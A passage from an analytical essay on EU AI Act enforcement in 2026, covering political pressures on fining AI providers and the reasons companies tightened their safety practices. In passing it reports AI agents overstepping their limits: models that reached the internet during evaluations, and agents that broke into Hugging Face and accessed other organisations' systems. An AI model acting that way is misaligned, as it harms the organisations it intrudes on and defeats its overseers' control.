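A case about safety might also provoke less anger than one about app stores or advertising. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, and American lawmakers have proposed that developers be able to shut down models that pose severe risks. Trump would find it harder to present a fine as an attack on American business if the company had lost control of an AI agent. He might do so anyway, especially if the fine reached a billion euros.

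American politics also shifted in November, when the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. The Commission hopes this will make an international agreement on AI easier, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. The election result does little to change the likelihood of a fine in the near term, because the president still controls most of the tools for retaliating against one.

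### Investment, European industry and calls for enforcement

The Commission also wants more AI in Europe. In July 2026, two weeks before the power to fine began, the AI Office published advice from more than 100 experts on how the EU could strengthen its "competitiveness, sovereignty and security" in frontier AI, according to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* (2026). The AI Office may hesitate to fine developers it is trying to attract. Any precedent would also apply to European companies, and the minimum cap of €15 million is a heavier burden for Mistral than for its American rivals.

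Industry pressure has already changed the AI Act, though not its rules on models. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier ruled out any delay that month. In November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems but not those for general-purpose models, even though the companies had asked for both. A model provider hoping for a last-minute delay in August 2027 can cite the postponement of the high-risk rules as a precedent, but the Commission has so far kept to the timetable for the provider's own duties.

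The EU also needs voluntary cooperation from the companies it supervises. Its cybersecurity agency wants to test the best models so that European organisations can prepare for AI-assisted attacks, but the AI Act lets the Commission demand access only to assess compliance or investigate systemic risks. A company in a bitter dispute with the Commission might be less willing to give access for other purposes. There is no sign that this has influenced a decision, but officials have probably thought about it.

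Members of parliament and civil society groups, by contrast, are pushing for stronger enforcement. Gao reports that Benifei has called for a more active AI Office. Before the powers began, researchers and campaigners asked the Commission to use them early, and Touzet said the first three to six months were "likely to set the tone for years". Those who signed the November letter also want full enforcement. Not all business groups side with the providers. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology firms, complained in July that Europe had met the Hugging Face break-in with "silence".

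Parliament can't order the Commission to fine anyone, but it has a say over the budget and therefore over the 38 new posts. It can also embarrass the Commission for inaction by asking what became of each request, and the summer's incidents have made such embarrassment more likely. If another agent breaks into a European hospital or bank while the Commission is still assessing replies, doing nothing could quickly become a greater political risk than annoying Washington.

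Politics seems more likely to affect the timing and size of a fine than to prevent one in a serious, well-documented case. But the Commission has little reason to start a trade dispute over a minor breach, such as a late report or a training summary with too little detail, when it can settle the matter quietly through dialogue.

### Why AI companies changed their practices in 2026

Several AI companies tightened their safety practices in 2026, but the order of events doesn't support crediting the threat of a fine for the largest changes. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, ten days before the Commission could fine anyone, because it had discovered that its models had reached the internet. It would very probably have done the same without the AI Act, since no company wants its models to break into other firms by accident.

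It is harder to tell what prompted developers to act in September. On Friday the 11th, the Commission warned of recalls and security researchers published their findings about RubyGems. That weekend, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading developers agreed to step up their work on safety. Euractiv reported that the immediate cause was a call for coordination from Anthropic's chief executive. Employees were also voicing concern in public at the time. On the 16th, OpenAI disclosed further cases of unexpected behaviour by its models and announced an internal system for reporting such cases faster.

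That system is the change the EU is most likely to have influenced, because the Commission had criticised incident reporting a few days earlier and was in contact with OpenAI about it. But the press had just revealed incidents that OpenAI had not disclosed, which was reason enough to act. Since January 2026, California had also required developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Faster internal reporting helps a company comply with both California's law and the EU's.

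American authorities and courts gave the companies other reasons to be careful. The US Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible breaches of consumer law, and CBS News reported in October that the agency had asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. The Commerce Department had shown in June that it could take Anthropic's best models off the market within a day. Bot Mutiny also lists a lawsuit connected with Hugging Face among the consequences of the OpenAI incidents. For companies with their headquarters and most of their staff and investors in the United States, these risks were at least as worrying as a European fine that might come in 2028.

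Customers probably mattered too, although there is less evidence of their influence. According to Faisal, OpenAI said on 1 October that it had warned more than 100 organisations that its agents may have accessed their systems. A bank deciding whether to let an AI agent into its network would take that into account. OpenAI stood to lose far more from such customers than from the maximum fine on its 2025 turnover. Its sales had grown so much that by September 2026 it could earn the amount of that fine in about three days.

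The EU deserves clearer credit for steps that companies had no other reason to take. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office because EU law calls for such reports. The companies also answered formal questions about their security, and most of the leading developers signed the Code of Practice. These steps give the Commission information it would not otherwise have, and some may have changed what happened inside the companies in ways outsiders can't see. For example, a safety team that has to explain its test environment to a regulator has a better case for fixing it.

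But even these examples don't isolate the effect of fines. Companies signed the Code a year before fines were possible, and OpenAI seems to have reported the break-in before 2 August or very soon after. The legal duty, or the wish to stay on good terms with the Commission, may have been enough.

The training summaries should be a clearer test of the Commission's new powers. They bring providers no obvious commercial benefit, and although California also requires some disclosure of training data, only the EU's template includes a list of the main websites a provider has scraped. Many companies published little or nothing in the year when they risked no fine. The incidents and the American investigations are unrelated to these summaries, so if those companies that received a request in August 2026 publish full ones soon afterwards, the Commission's powers will be the most likely reason.
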